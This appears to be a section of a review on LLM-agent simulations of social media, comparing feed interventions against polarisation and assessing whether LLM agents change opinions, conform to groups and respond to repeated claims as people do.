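Larooij and Törnberg argue from the baseline that segregation, unequal attention and the reach of partisans can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". They propose that reposting and following reinforce each other. When an agent reposts something, its followers discover the author, and some then follow that author. Partisan choices about what to repost therefore also determine who gains an audience. If this is right, adjusting the feed will achieve little, and reform has to change how networks grow.

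But the baseline did have a recommendation algorithm, which filled half of every feed with strangers' posts chosen for their popularity. The chronological version tests the claim better because it replaced that selection with the newest posts.

Segregation was no lower under the chronological feed, so the popularity ranking did not cause it, although the partisan wording of the profiles might have. Partisans also kept their advantage. The ranking did, however, cause much of the inequality in attention. If the agents had followed one another at random, chance alone would have produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.21 for followers. Chance would also have produced a coefficient of about 0.50 for reposts, because the average post received only 1.1 reposts. The chronological feed removed about half of the inequality above these levels for both followers and reposts.

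The repost loop could explain the remaining half, but so could follower counts, which agents in the chronological version could still see. Showing newest posts first and hiding those counts in the same version would help separate the two causes.

### Ranking posts by likes from the other side

Two years earlier, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) tested a different kind of bridging in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* and reported a more encouraging result. They ranked posts by the number of likes from the opposing party, regardless of the text. A Republican's post rose in the feed when Democrats liked it, and vice versa.

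The 500 agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, represented Twitter users from the 2020 ANES. The simulation covered about one day in July 2020. Agents chose from 15 real news stories and shared one with a comment, then other agents liked the posts or replied. Each agent followed 30 others, mostly with similar politics. The researchers compared three feeds:

| Feed | Whose posts appear | What moves a post up |
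|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | Those the agent follows | Likes and comments |
| All accounts | Everyone's | Likes and comments |
| Bridging | Everyone's | Likes from the opposing party |

The researchers expected the first feed to be polite but segregated, the second to be more mixed but more hostile, and the bridging feed to be mixed without extra hostility. They measured mixing with an E-I index of likes and comments, and hostility with Perspective API. The results broadly matched expectations. The conventional feeds either kept the parties apart or increased toxicity, while bridging increased contact across party lines and made those exchanges less toxic.

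The fairest comparison is between bridging and the feed of all accounts, because only the ranking differs. The feed of followed accounts also draws on a different pool of authors. In either comparison, the contact measure is close to what bridging selects for, since a post that opponents have already liked will probably get more likes from them when the platform shows it to more of them. The toxicity result is more independent of how bridging selects posts.

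Bridging might also have worked by shifting discussion away from politics. The day's news included the pandemic, the Black Lives Matter protests and the cancellation of the minor league baseball season. A post about baseball can get likes from users in both parties without improving any political conversation. Measuring toxicity only in political posts would show whether this happened.

Several differences could explain why bridging seemed to work better here than on the later platform. A like or comment requires less commitment than a follow, so an agent might reply politely to an opponent it would never follow. The agents were also less political. Most had no party, and if a respondent never discussed politics on social media, Törnberg and colleagues left political views out of the agent's profile. Party labels and hates strongly affect agents' ties, so this difference alone could matter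 more than the choice of ranking.

### Opposing posts, neutral posts and open discussion

Exposure to opposing views is the most obvious remedy for an echo chamber, but it can provoke hostility. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) compared it with two gentler remedies, using data from 1,000 Twitter users who had discussed the #MeToo movement. GPT-3.5 controlled 300 influential or active users, and numerical formulas updated the opinions of the other 700. This mixture makes large simulations feasible, but influence can run only from the 300 to the 700.

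One version showed agents opposing opinions, another showed them neutral ones, and a third encouraged them to post under public hashtags that served as open spaces for debate. The researchers measured toxicity and homogeneity, meaning how closely agents' posts resembled those they read.

| Remedy | Homogeneity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing opinions | 0.855 | 0.143 |
| Neutral opinions | 0.858 | 0.130 |
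| Public hashtags | 0.896 | 0.116 |

Mou and colleagues conclude that all three remedies reduce echo chambers and that opposing opinions can make a community more toxic. Their table has no row for an untreated network, so it supports only comparisons among the remedies. The hashtag version had the lowest toxicity, 18% below that of opposing opinions, but it was also the most homogeneous, meaning that its agents read the posts most like their own.

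That may be less worrying than it sounds, because agents writing under the same hashtag might use similar words even when they disagree. Another weakness of the comparison is that the debates may have contained little real opposition. The researchers acknowledge that the LLM agents struggled to write anything that did not support the movement.

Wang and colleagues tested how opposing posts affect opinions rather than tone. Without any remedy, the variance of opinions on their scale-free network of 50 agents rose by 0.584 over 30 days. They then reran the network from the same starting point with an "active nudge". Whenever an agent expressed a polarised view, the simulator showed it a contrary view from another agent. A separate version used a passive nudge, which sent agents with extreme views general reminders to keep an open mind, such as "Issues are rarely black and white".

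With either nudge, opinions were less spread out than in the untreated network, neighbours' opinions were less alike, and fewer agents held extreme views. The agent that came to reject euthanasia firmly by the eighth day in the untreated network became mildly opposed on the fifth day when nudged, and its opposition did not grow stronger.

Both nudges have features that make them likely to succeed in the simulation. The active nudge partly lifts the rule that agents hear only from neighbours within 2 points of their own opinion, so its benefit in practice depends on whether real feeds filter out opposing views as strictly.

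One of the passive nudge's sample messages describes many issues as "complex and multifaceted", the same words the agent in the euthanasia example used for its neutral opinion at the start. An LLM that reads the phrase may simply repeat it, and the simulator would then record a moderate opinion. It would be useful to test a reminder with the same meaning in different words, and an irrelevant message of the same length.

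### Recommending people or recommending posts

The remedies described so far add something to the feed, but existing recommendations may contribute to polarisation. A platform can recommend a person, which creates a lasting tie, or a single post, which leaves the network unchanged. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared these two kinds of recommendation in networks of 100 agents over 200 steps, with ten paired runs.

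The recommended people or readers were similar to the agent in one of two ways. A simple rule favoured agents that shared many contacts. A more elaborate rule, based on a random walk through the network, also favoured agents with similar opinions. Before the run, the person-recommending versions added 200 ties to a network that had about 250, and every agent accepted them. The post-recommending versions showed each new post to four extra agents. The researchers chose these numbers so that both would reach about the same audience:

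Added ties = (number of agents / 2) × extra readers per post

With 100 agents and four extra readers, this gives 200 ties. A typical post then reaches about nine agents instead of five.

All four versions increased the variance of opinions from a baseline of 0.64, by between 0.05 when the platform recommended people with shared contacts and 0.12 when it recommended posts to agents with similar opinions. The mean distance from neutral rose from 0.80 to between 0.90 and 0.92, and the test results imply that it rose in all ten runs under every version. Recommending people and recommending posts had broadly similar effects, so choosing one over the other would not avoid the problem.

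Part of the increase came from the extra reading. To check this, the researchers stopped each version once its agents had received as many posts as baseline agents did in 200 steps, which took 113 steps on average.

| Version | Increase in variance after 200 steps | Increase with equal reading |
|---|---|---|
| People with shared contacts | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Posts, to agents with similar opinions | 0.12 | 0.08 |

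Increases of 0.04 to 0.05 also remained in the other two versions when the amount of reading was equal. These are small compared with the variation between runs, and the researchers don't report significance tests for them. The results therefore suggest, but don't firmly establish, that the choice of recommendations matters apart from their number.

The prompt also influences the direction of the effect, because it tells agents that a post they agree with can move them towards "a more extreme version of your existing view". Recommendations based on similarity show agents more posts they agree with, so some increase in extremity was likely from the start. This objection applies less to the comparison between people and posts, because both used the same prompt.

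### Defending a network against manipulators

In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (June 2026), Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan tested defences against accounts that set out to divide people. They ran the tests on synthetic networks and on real ones from Twitter and Reddit. In the standard attack, six accounts moved to the nearest extreme of opinion, posted as often as possible and never changed their minds. The attack did most damage when the researchers spread these accounts across different communities.

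The defences were of two kinds. Some relied on moderators, which were ordinary accounts with new instructions. Neutral moderators always held an opinion of 0. Contrarian moderators took the side opposite to most of their neighbours. The other defences changed the whole platform:

- Agents also saw neutral posts from outside the network.
- Agents also saw randomly chosen earlier posts.
- Each agent received extra ties from randomly chosen strangers.
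- Each reader had a 50% chance of missing any post by an author whose opinion was more than 0.5 from neutral.
- Every agent became more active.

Over ten runs per setting, the defences reduced the effect of the attack, but opinions generally remained more divided than in a network that had not been attacked. Contrarian moderators generally worked better than neutral ones in highly polarised networks under attack, but without an attack they could make polarisation worse. This is probably because their formula moves a contrarian all the way to −1 or +1 however slightly its neighbours lean, making it an extremist even in a calm network.

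Among the changes to the whole platform, greater activity had a notable effect because it reduced the manipulators' share of posts. If six manipulators have an activity of 1 and 94 other agents have an activity of 0.1, the manipulators write 6 of every 15.4 posts, or 39%. If the other agents' activity rises to 0.3, the manipulators' share falls to 18%. The simulation has a fixed number of posts, so the ordinary agents' extra posts replace some of the manipulators' posts. On a real platform, greater participation would add posts instead, and the manipulators could post as much as before.

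The measure of polarisation also exaggerates some of these effects, because it includes the manipulators and moderators. In a network of 100, moving six neutral accounts to the extremes, three on each side, adds 0.06 to the variance even if no one else's opinion changes. Fixing a moderator's opinion at 0 lowers the variance. Leaving these accounts out of the calculation would show how far everyone else had moved.

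The published prompt may also introduce error. It puts the word "Supporting" in front of every post an agent reads, even one that opposes the proposal, which could make critical posts harder to interpret. This affects all versions alike, but it may change how well contrarian moderators work, since their posts need to express clear opposition.

### Letting a program search for the policy

In all these trials, researchers chose the remedies. *PolicySim* instead uses a program to search for a policy that achieves a given goal, such as more conversation between opponents.

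It also trains the agents rather than relying on prompts alone. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on what real Twitter users did in response to events. They then trained it on pairs of responses, one from the real user and one from the original model, to favour the real one. The trained agents chose the same action as the user 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the untrained model. When another LLM rated how convincingly each agent imitated human activity, the trained agents scored 59 out of 100, while a larger untrained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 72.

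The policy search uses a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options, observes a reward and learns which choices pay off in which circumstances. Each option here is a post to show to a particular user. One neural network predicts the reward, and a second estimates how far that prediction might be too low, which encourages the program to try options it knows little about. When the goal is conversation between opponents, the reward is:

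Reward = (|s − r| / 2) × h × max(0, 1 − 4τ)

The author's stance is s and the reader's is r, both on a scale from −1 to +1. The weight h depends on the type of reaction, and τ is the reaction's toxicity, from 0 to 1. If a reader at −0.6 replies to an author at +1 with a toxicity of 0.05, and h is 1, the reward is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The reward is zero if the toxicity is 0.25 or more.

The simulation was about anti-abortion legislation and used real news from late June 2022, after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The table compares the original platform with the new method and two standard bandit methods, epsilon-greedy and UCB. A positive stance means support for the legislation.

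| Policy | Interactions between opponents | Toxicity | Average stance | Spread of stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 4% | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.47 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.184 | 0.42 |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.34 |
| New method | 56% | 0.039 | 0.376 | 0.48 |

The new method achieved its goal. Opponents interacted far more, and toxicity fell by about 30%. *PolicySim* also reports that the spread of stances shrank, but its table shows a slight increase. The standard method, UCB, brought stances closer together but made language more toxic. A platform that wanted civil conversation would therefore choose a different policy from one that wanted less disagreement.

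The average stance also moved considerably towards support for the legislation, although the reward favoured neither side. If real users responded the same way, a platform trying to promote conversation would also shift opinion on abortion. But the shift may partly reflect how the simulation measures stances. An LLM infers them from what agents post and share, so an agent that starts to share opponents' posts could appear to have changed its stance.

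The network is also unusually sparse. The Twitter sample has only 302 ties among 924 users, so at least a third of the users have none. The policy controlled most of what the agents simulating these users saw, so it had far more influence than it would on a platform where people follow hundreds of accounts.

Automated search also carries a risk that a fixed remedy does not, because it keeps whatever makes the agents respond, even if people wouldn't respond the same way. If agents react politely to a certain style of post only because of how their model was trained, the search will find and use that style. Testing the finished policy on agents that run on a different model would reveal the most obvious cases.

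The same system can also be used to limit misinformation by controlling how often each user's posts appear. When a fifth of users began by posting a false message, its policy reduced the share of misinformation from 40% to 24%, compared with 26% under epsilon-greedy.

### Where the trials agree and conflict

The results are most consistent for recommendations based on similarity, which left opinions more divided in two simulations. Results for opposing posts vary the most, partly because each trial measured a different outcome. Opposing posts could moderate opinions, as Wang and colleagues found, without creating the new ties that Larooij and Törnberg looked for. In the table, "June" and "October" distinguish the two 2026 studies by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues.

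| Intervention | Trial | Outcome measured | Direction and size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging, by empathy and reasoning | Larooij and Törnberg | Cross-party ties | Up, from 8% to 13% | Same direction as bridging by likes |
| Bridging, by opponents' likes | Törnberg and colleagues | Cross-party likes and comments; toxicity | Contact up, toxicity down | Same direction, but a different rule and outcome |
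| Newest posts first | Larooij and Törnberg | Cross-party ties; Gini for followers | Ties no better; Gini down from 0.83 to 0.51 | No second trial |
| Opposing posts | Larooij and Törnberg | Cross-party ties and attention | Little change | Conflicts with hopes for more contact |
| Opposing posts | Mou and colleagues | Toxicity | 0.143, the highest of three remedies | Suggests a cost in hostility |
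| Opposing posts | Wang and colleagues | Variance of opinions | Down | Conflicts with contrarian moderators in calm networks |
| Contrarian moderators | Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, June | Variance of opinions | Down under attack; can rise otherwise | Depends on the starting network |
| Neutral posts | Mou and colleagues | Toxicity | 0.130, lower than with opposing posts | Agrees that neutral posts are gentler |
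| Reminders to keep an open mind | Wang and colleagues | Variance of opinions | Down | Agrees with neutral posts under attack |
| Neutral posts under attack | Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, June | Variance of opinions | Down, but generally not to the level before the attack | Agrees on direction |
| Recommending similar people or posts | Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, October | Variance of opinions | Up by 0.05 to 0.12 | Agrees with the standard recommender below |
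| Standard recommender | *PolicySim* | Spread of stances | Up | Agrees on direction |
| Automated search for a policy | *PolicySim* | Interactions between opponents; spread of stances | Interactions up from 4% to 56%; spread almost unchanged | More contact without closer opinions |

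## Whether agents change their minds as people do

Some simulated trials ended with agents holding more moderate or more extreme opinions than they started with. Real users would move the same way only if agents update their beliefs much as people do. Researchers can test this separately by giving a person and an agent the same messages and comparing what each believes afterwards.

### One agent for each person

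Pohl, Mehta and colleagues recruited 430 people for *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, published in July 2026. The 391 who completed the survey on time matched the British population in gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statements concerned a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw negated versions of the statements.

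After each rating, participants read three comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some saw two comments in favour and one against, others saw the reverse, and the rest saw fairly neutral ones. Participants then rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 belief updates.

For each update, an LLM received the person's starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographic details, answers to a short personality test and the same three comments. It then predicted the person's final stance and ranking. The table shows the average difference between the predicted and real final stances, with positive and negative errors cancelling out. The p-value is the chance of an average at least this far from zero if the model had no bias. Pohl and colleagues tested six models, so they counted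 only p-values below 0.0083 as evidence of bias.

| Model | Average difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.07 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | 0.082 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.520 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.01 | 0.752 |

Only Llama was clearly biased, and its bias was just 3% of the length of the scale. However, a model can have no average bias and still be wrong about nearly everyone, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

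### When errors cancel out

Consider four invented people, of whom only Bram changes his mind.

| | Starting stance | Real final stance | Model's prediction | Prediction that nobody changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Bram | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Clare | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Dan | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Average difference | | | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average size of error | | | 1 | 0.5 |

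The model is wrong about all four people, but its average difference is zero because its errors cancel out. The rule that nobody changes is wrong only about Bram. Its average difference is not zero, which makes it look biased, but its typical error is half the model's.

Pohl and colleagues also reported the average size of the error for two more model families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model had the smallest error, at 0.69 points, and the best Qwen3.5 model had an error of 0.78. Larger models generally had smaller errors, but bias did not follow this pattern. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, showed no significant bias, whereas the largest, with 122 billion, did. Someone who chose a model for its low bias could therefore end up with one of the least accurate.

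The best Gemma model's error of 0.69 needs to be compared with a simple baseline, such as predicting that nobody changes their stance. This baseline requires no model, and its average error equals the average size of the real changes. The paper shows that average only in a chart, but it gives the standard deviation of the size of the changes as 0.87, which is consistent with averages both above and below 0.69. For example, if 60% of people kept their stance, 24% moved by one point, 11% by two and 5% by three, the baseline's error would be 0.61, lower than Gemma's. If the shares were 44%, 36%, 15% and 5%, it would be 0.81, higher than Gemma's. Anyone could calculate the exact average from the public data, but until someone does, it is unclear whether the best of these models predicts people's final stances any better than assuming that the comments had no effect.

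The models' stances also changed differently from people's, much as in the invented example. People kept their starting stance more often than the models did, but those who moved tended to move further. On average, the models' stances changed slightly more, and the size of the change varied less from case to case. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions tend to take an action whenever a prompt mentions it as an option, though they didn't test this.

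The predicted final stances were also too neutral. All six models produced distributions that differed significantly from the human one, mostly with too many neutral answers and too few strong ones, though Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini were partial exceptions. This may be compatible with the exaggeration that Nudo and colleagues found in agents built from tweet histories, since an agent could write extreme replies and still give a moderate rating. Nudo and colleagues scored public replies about an election, while Pohl's team asked for a private rating on less partisan topics.

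Agents' tendency to drift towards neutral opinions can distort a trial even when the baseline uses the same model. If each update moves agents slightly towards the middle whatever they read, a remedy that shows them extra posts will trigger extra updates and so appear to moderate opinions. To rule this out, researchers can give the baseline agents the same number of extra posts on an unrelated subject.

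### Which arguments work

Whether an agent moves by the right amount is a separate matter from whether the right arguments move it. Pohl and colleagues compared each participant's ranking of the three comments with the ranking by that person's agent, using Kendall's coefficient:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite rankings, and unrelated rankings average 0. The six models scored between −0.04 and +0.02, so their rankings were essentially unrelated to what the person had found convincing.

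Part of the reason is that participants disagreed about which comments were most convincing. Some ranked a comment first that others ranked last, so every comment's average rank was close to the middle. No model could predict such personal tastes from a short profile, and a fairer standard would be how well two randomly chosen people agree. However, the models' rankings were much too uniform, and the same comments ranked highest whichever person the model was imitating. A well-made post may therefore sway nearly everyone who sees it in a simulated network, when it would divide readers in a real network.

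*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) makes a much larger comparison using records from ChangeMyView, where posters award a "delta" to any reply that has changed their view. It uses 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same post, only one of which had earned a delta. Eight LLMs played the poster and judged each reply separately.

By design, half the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 53.9% (kappa 0.079). The human labels probably limit how high a model could score, since an author may be persuaded without awarding a delta or may never read a reply. But random mistakes in the labels can't explain why the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of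 them agreed with people.

The models also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. Their error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. Switching a simulation from GLM-4.7 to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would therefore make the whole population more than twice as easy to persuade. All eight models were harder to persuade when the prompt asked for a prediction about the author instead of asking the model to play the author.

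Some features of a reply worked on both people and LLMs. Longer replies and replies with links did better, and longer or more rigid original posts were harder to overturn. Other features worked differently:

| Feature of the reply | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary that differs from the original post | More persuaded | Less persuaded |
| Confident, definite wording | More persuaded | No clear effect |
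| Words such as "we" and "our" | No clear effect | Less persuaded |

Chen and colleagues also found that LLMs gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. They found no measurable difference in how well the models matched people between arguments about facts, values and policy.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested LLM persuaders on several kinds of simulated listener. Trivial arguments persuaded the LLM listeners, but a listener built on an explicit probabilistic model of beliefs resisted them. Which persuader did best also depended on the listener. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, looked far less persuasive against the probabilistic listener.

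This is a problem for testing remedies that work by persuasion. A simulation could rank a corrective message that cites an expert above one that tells a moving story, when real users would respond better to the story. Repeating the trial with another LLM may not reveal the mistake, because LLMs respond to many of the same features of a message. The reminders to keep an open mind that Wang and colleagues tested worked on LLMs, but on this evidence that is a weak guide to whether they would work on people.

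### Which details about a person matter

Builders often give agents an age, an education and a personality, hoping they will respond to arguments as such people would. Pohl and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the profile for three of their models, but always kept the starting stance and familiarity with the topic. The table shows the average difference between the agents' final stances and the real ones.

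| Profile | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| No demographics | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| No personality | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Neither | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The results don't follow a consistent pattern. Qwen's bias became significant when the profile left out demographics, but not when it left out personality traits as well, which is hard to explain except as noise. GPT-5 Mini was slightly less biased when the profile had neither demographics nor personality traits than when it had both.

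These are again average differences, so they can't show whether the profile helped with individuals. The better evidence is what predicted belief change among the participants themselves: their starting stance, the topic, their familiarity with it, and working part-time rather than full-time. Part of the starting stance's influence is built into the scale, since someone who already strongly agrees can only stay or move down. The part-time result could easily be a coincidence, because the researchers tested more than a dozen characteristics. Nothing else in the participants' demographics or personality had a noticeable effect. If such details barely affect how people respond to comments, adding them to a prompt can't make agents much more accurate.

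Agents can show effects that people don't. Agreeableness predicted stance changes in Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, while ethnicity and qualifications predicted them in GPT-5.2. A trial using these models might suggest that a remedy works best on agreeable users or graduates, when the pattern comes from how the models portray such people.

Starting stances matter much more, and the models predicted them poorly. In a further test, each model first predicted the participant's starting stance from the rest of the profile, then updated that prediction after reading the comments. All six predicted strong starting opinions for too few people. The final stances they predicted then differed significantly from the real ones, even for the five models that had shown no clear bias before.

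Pohl and colleagues conclude that simulations of belief change can't be reliable without realistic starting stances. Their advice is sound, but their test doesn't show that a wrong starting stance makes the simulated change less accurate. If a model places a person's starting stance one point too low and then moves it by exactly the right amount, the final stance is still one point too low. A more direct test would compare the model's change from a guessed stance of, say, +1 with the changes of real participants who started at +1.

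### Agreeing with the group

The participants in that experiment read comments by strangers but did not see what a wider group thought. Social pressure is stronger when people can see what everyone around them thinks. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) put LLMs in the place of participants in an existing study of this kind. The 341 participants had each completed three rounds about either immigration or oil and fuel. In every round they rated a true or false statement from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings and reasons, rated the statement again, and chose whom to follow. Each of 12 open models repeated all 1,023 rounds. In each round, the model was given the participant's demographic details and personality scores and saw the same people's answers.

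Here too, the models' first ratings did not match people's. Participants gave an average first rating of 2.25. The six models that answer directly averaged 2.55, and the six "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 1.45. To turn the models' distribution of ratings into the human one, ratings would have to move by an average of 0.50 points for the direct models and 0.85 for the reasoning models, compared with 0.06 between two random halves of the human sample. The model that best matched individual participants had a correlation of only 0.31 with their ratings. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models were better at detecting this. If so, those models were checking the claims when they should have been imitating people who believed them.

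The researchers measured conformity by correlating the change in each participant's rating with the gap between the participant's first rating and the average rating they were shown.

| | Models | Same participants |
|---|---|---|
| Six direct models, average | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Six reasoning models, average | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Eleven of the 12 models followed the group more consistently than people did, and for eight of them the difference was statistically significant. The exception, a small Qwen model, scored −0.02 and lowers the average for the reasoning models. The other five reasoning models averaged 0.45.

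These correlations measure how consistently ratings moved towards the group, not how far they moved. An agent that always moved a tenth of the way would have a correlation of 1. But people also changed their ratings by less than the models did, so the models were more pliable in both respects. The instruction to give a reason "explaining your update" may have contributed, because it implies that the rating will change. Requesting a reason for keeping or changing the rating would be a fairer test.

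The models seemed to do better at choosing whom to follow. The average rating of the people a model chose correlated strongly with the average rating of those the participant had chosen. But some of that correlation is automatic, because the model and the participant picked from the same list. If everyone on one list rated the statement 3 or 4, and everyone on another rated it 0 or 1, even random choices would produce a high correlation. The study would need to report the correlation for random choices to show how much better than chance the models did.

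Proma and colleagues also conclude that the models had a weaker tendency than people to follow others like themselves. On average, participants followed people 0.95 points from their own first rating, compared with about 1.14 points for the models. This difference may be another effect of the models' inaccurate first ratings. Suppose that a participant begins at 3 and follows people who average 3. If the model begins at 1 and picks the same people, it will appear to have followed people 2 points away from its own first rating. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the strong segregation that other researchers have seen when profiles carry party labels.

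The largest comparison of agents with people in group discussion is *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), led by Yun-Shiuan Chuang, who also led the ten-agent experiment on factual claims. In the study, 2,788 Americans discussed 107 divisive topics in 697 groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 to 6 and gave a reason. Over three rounds, they wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes with each of the other three members in turn, then privately rated the statement again. Because the researchers recorded everything each person saw, they could build an agent for every participant and replay the discussion.

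People's opinions barely converged. The table shows how much the spread (standard deviation) of private opinions within a group changed over the discussion. It also shows the results after fine-tuning each model on what participants in other groups had written.

| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics seen in training: original model | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
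| Topics seen in training: fine-tuned | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| New topics: original model | −0.08 | −0.47 | −0.67 | −0.62 |
| New topics: fine-tuned | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The original models converged between three and eight times as much as the human participants. A likely reason is that the models gave too much weight to each partner's views. Participants also moved towards their partners' views, but only slightly. Chuang and colleagues fitted an averaging formula to the human data. In the best fit, people kept 92.4% of their private opinion in each round and took the other 7.6% from a partner's public post. At that rate, 79% of the starting opinion would remain after three rounds.

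One participant firmly disagreed that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and still did in the last round. The agent based on this person wrote "I've had a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale. The fine-tuned version still firmly disagreed, as the person had.

Fine-tuning brought the spread of opinions much closer to the human figure, but it helped less on new topics, where the trained Qwen still converged more than three times as much as people. It was also less successful at predicting how individuals' opinions changed. A group can end with the right amount of disagreement even if the wrong members have changed their minds, and for topics seen in training, the trained Llama's predicted change in private opinion was still off by 0.90 points on average, down from 1.73.

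Simulations with untrained agents will probably overstate the effect of remedies that rely on social pressure, such as moderators, displays of what most users think, and feeds that surround someone with opponents. They will probably also overstate the effect of the attackers in the trials by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, since accounts that try to drag a network to the extremes also benefit from easily swayed neighbours. The direction of such an effect may still be right, but comparisons between kinds of remedy are less reliable. For example, a remedy that works through visible majorities has an advantage in simulation over one that gives people time to reflect.

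### Seeing the same claim again

Changes to a feed can also influence people without argument or pressure, by altering how often they see something. Psychologists have known since 1977 that people tend to judge a repeated claim as more true than a new one, even when the repeated claim is false. This illusory truth effect matters for any remedy that limits how often viral posts appear.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether agents show the illusory truth effect. An LLM played a user scrolling through five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The LLM then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. It rated them for truth, importance, interest or sentiment in separate runs, because a rise on every scale would suggest that familiarity makes the model more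 favourable in general. The researchers used 100 statements, each in ten different sets of feeds, and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how repetition changed the ratings.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
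| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repeating statements affected each model's ratings differently. It mainly raised Gemma's ratings of truth, but it raised Qwen's ratings of importance even more than its ratings of truth. Llama rated repeated statements as very slightly truer but less important, less interesting and less positive. GPT-5-nano's ratings of truth did not change significantly, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

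Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Gemma for simulations of misinformation as the closest to human behaviour. But they tested no human participants, so they can't say whether a rise of nearly one point on a seven-point scale is realistic. The timing also differed from the original experiment, where students saw the statements in sessions two weeks apart, whereas the model still had all five repetitions in its prompt when it gave its ratings.

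The same platform change could therefore succeed or fail depending on the model. Limiting repeated posts would make agents running on Gemma or Qwen less likely to believe a false claim, but would have almost no effect on agents running on GPT-5-nano. The outcome also depends on the agents' memory. If agents carry only a stance from one step to the next, as in the simulations by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, they have no record of having seen a post before, so no repetition effect is possible.

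The other posts in the feed also accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, slightly more than the statement itself. When a new ranking changes what an agent believes about a post, the cause may therefore be the posts that now surround it. To test this, researchers need to vary the surrounding posts. Rerunning the same feed does not help, because the models gave practically identical ratings each time, even at settings meant to make their answers more varied.

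### How errors could build up

Most of these comparisons cover a single update, while a simulation may run for hundreds of steps, each starting from the opinions the last one produced. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift". Even if agents begin with real people's stances, small errors in the first round make the second round's starting point slightly unrealistic, and the population may move further from human behaviour as the run continues.

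How serious this is depends on how much of each error survives. In a simple case:

Error after this round = a × error after the last round + b

Each round adds a new error, b, and carries over a share, a, of the old error. Here b is set to 0.12, the bias of Llama 3.3 in a single update. If nothing corrects the errors, a is 1 and the population is off by 1.2 points after ten rounds, on a scale 4 points long. If a fifth of the error disappears each round, a is 0.8, and the error is 0.54 points after ten rounds and never exceeds 0.6. If agents' mistakes influence their neighbours, a could be greater than 1, and the error would grow faster each round.

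None of these studies measured drift. Pohl's participants updated each opinion only once, so drift is only inferred from that experiment. Proma's team treated every round as independent, partly to stop errors from cascading, so it could not observe drift either.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Chuang and colleagues, who compared agents that saw what the real participants had written up to that point with agents that saw mostly their own and one another's messages. Errors were consistently larger in the second version, even after fine-tuning. But the real messages also show how the person's opinion has developed, so an agent without them loses information as well as inheriting errors. The experiment also had only three rounds, too few to show whether the gap would keep growing or level off. Finding out would require human groups that talk for many more rounds, with a private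 rating after each one.

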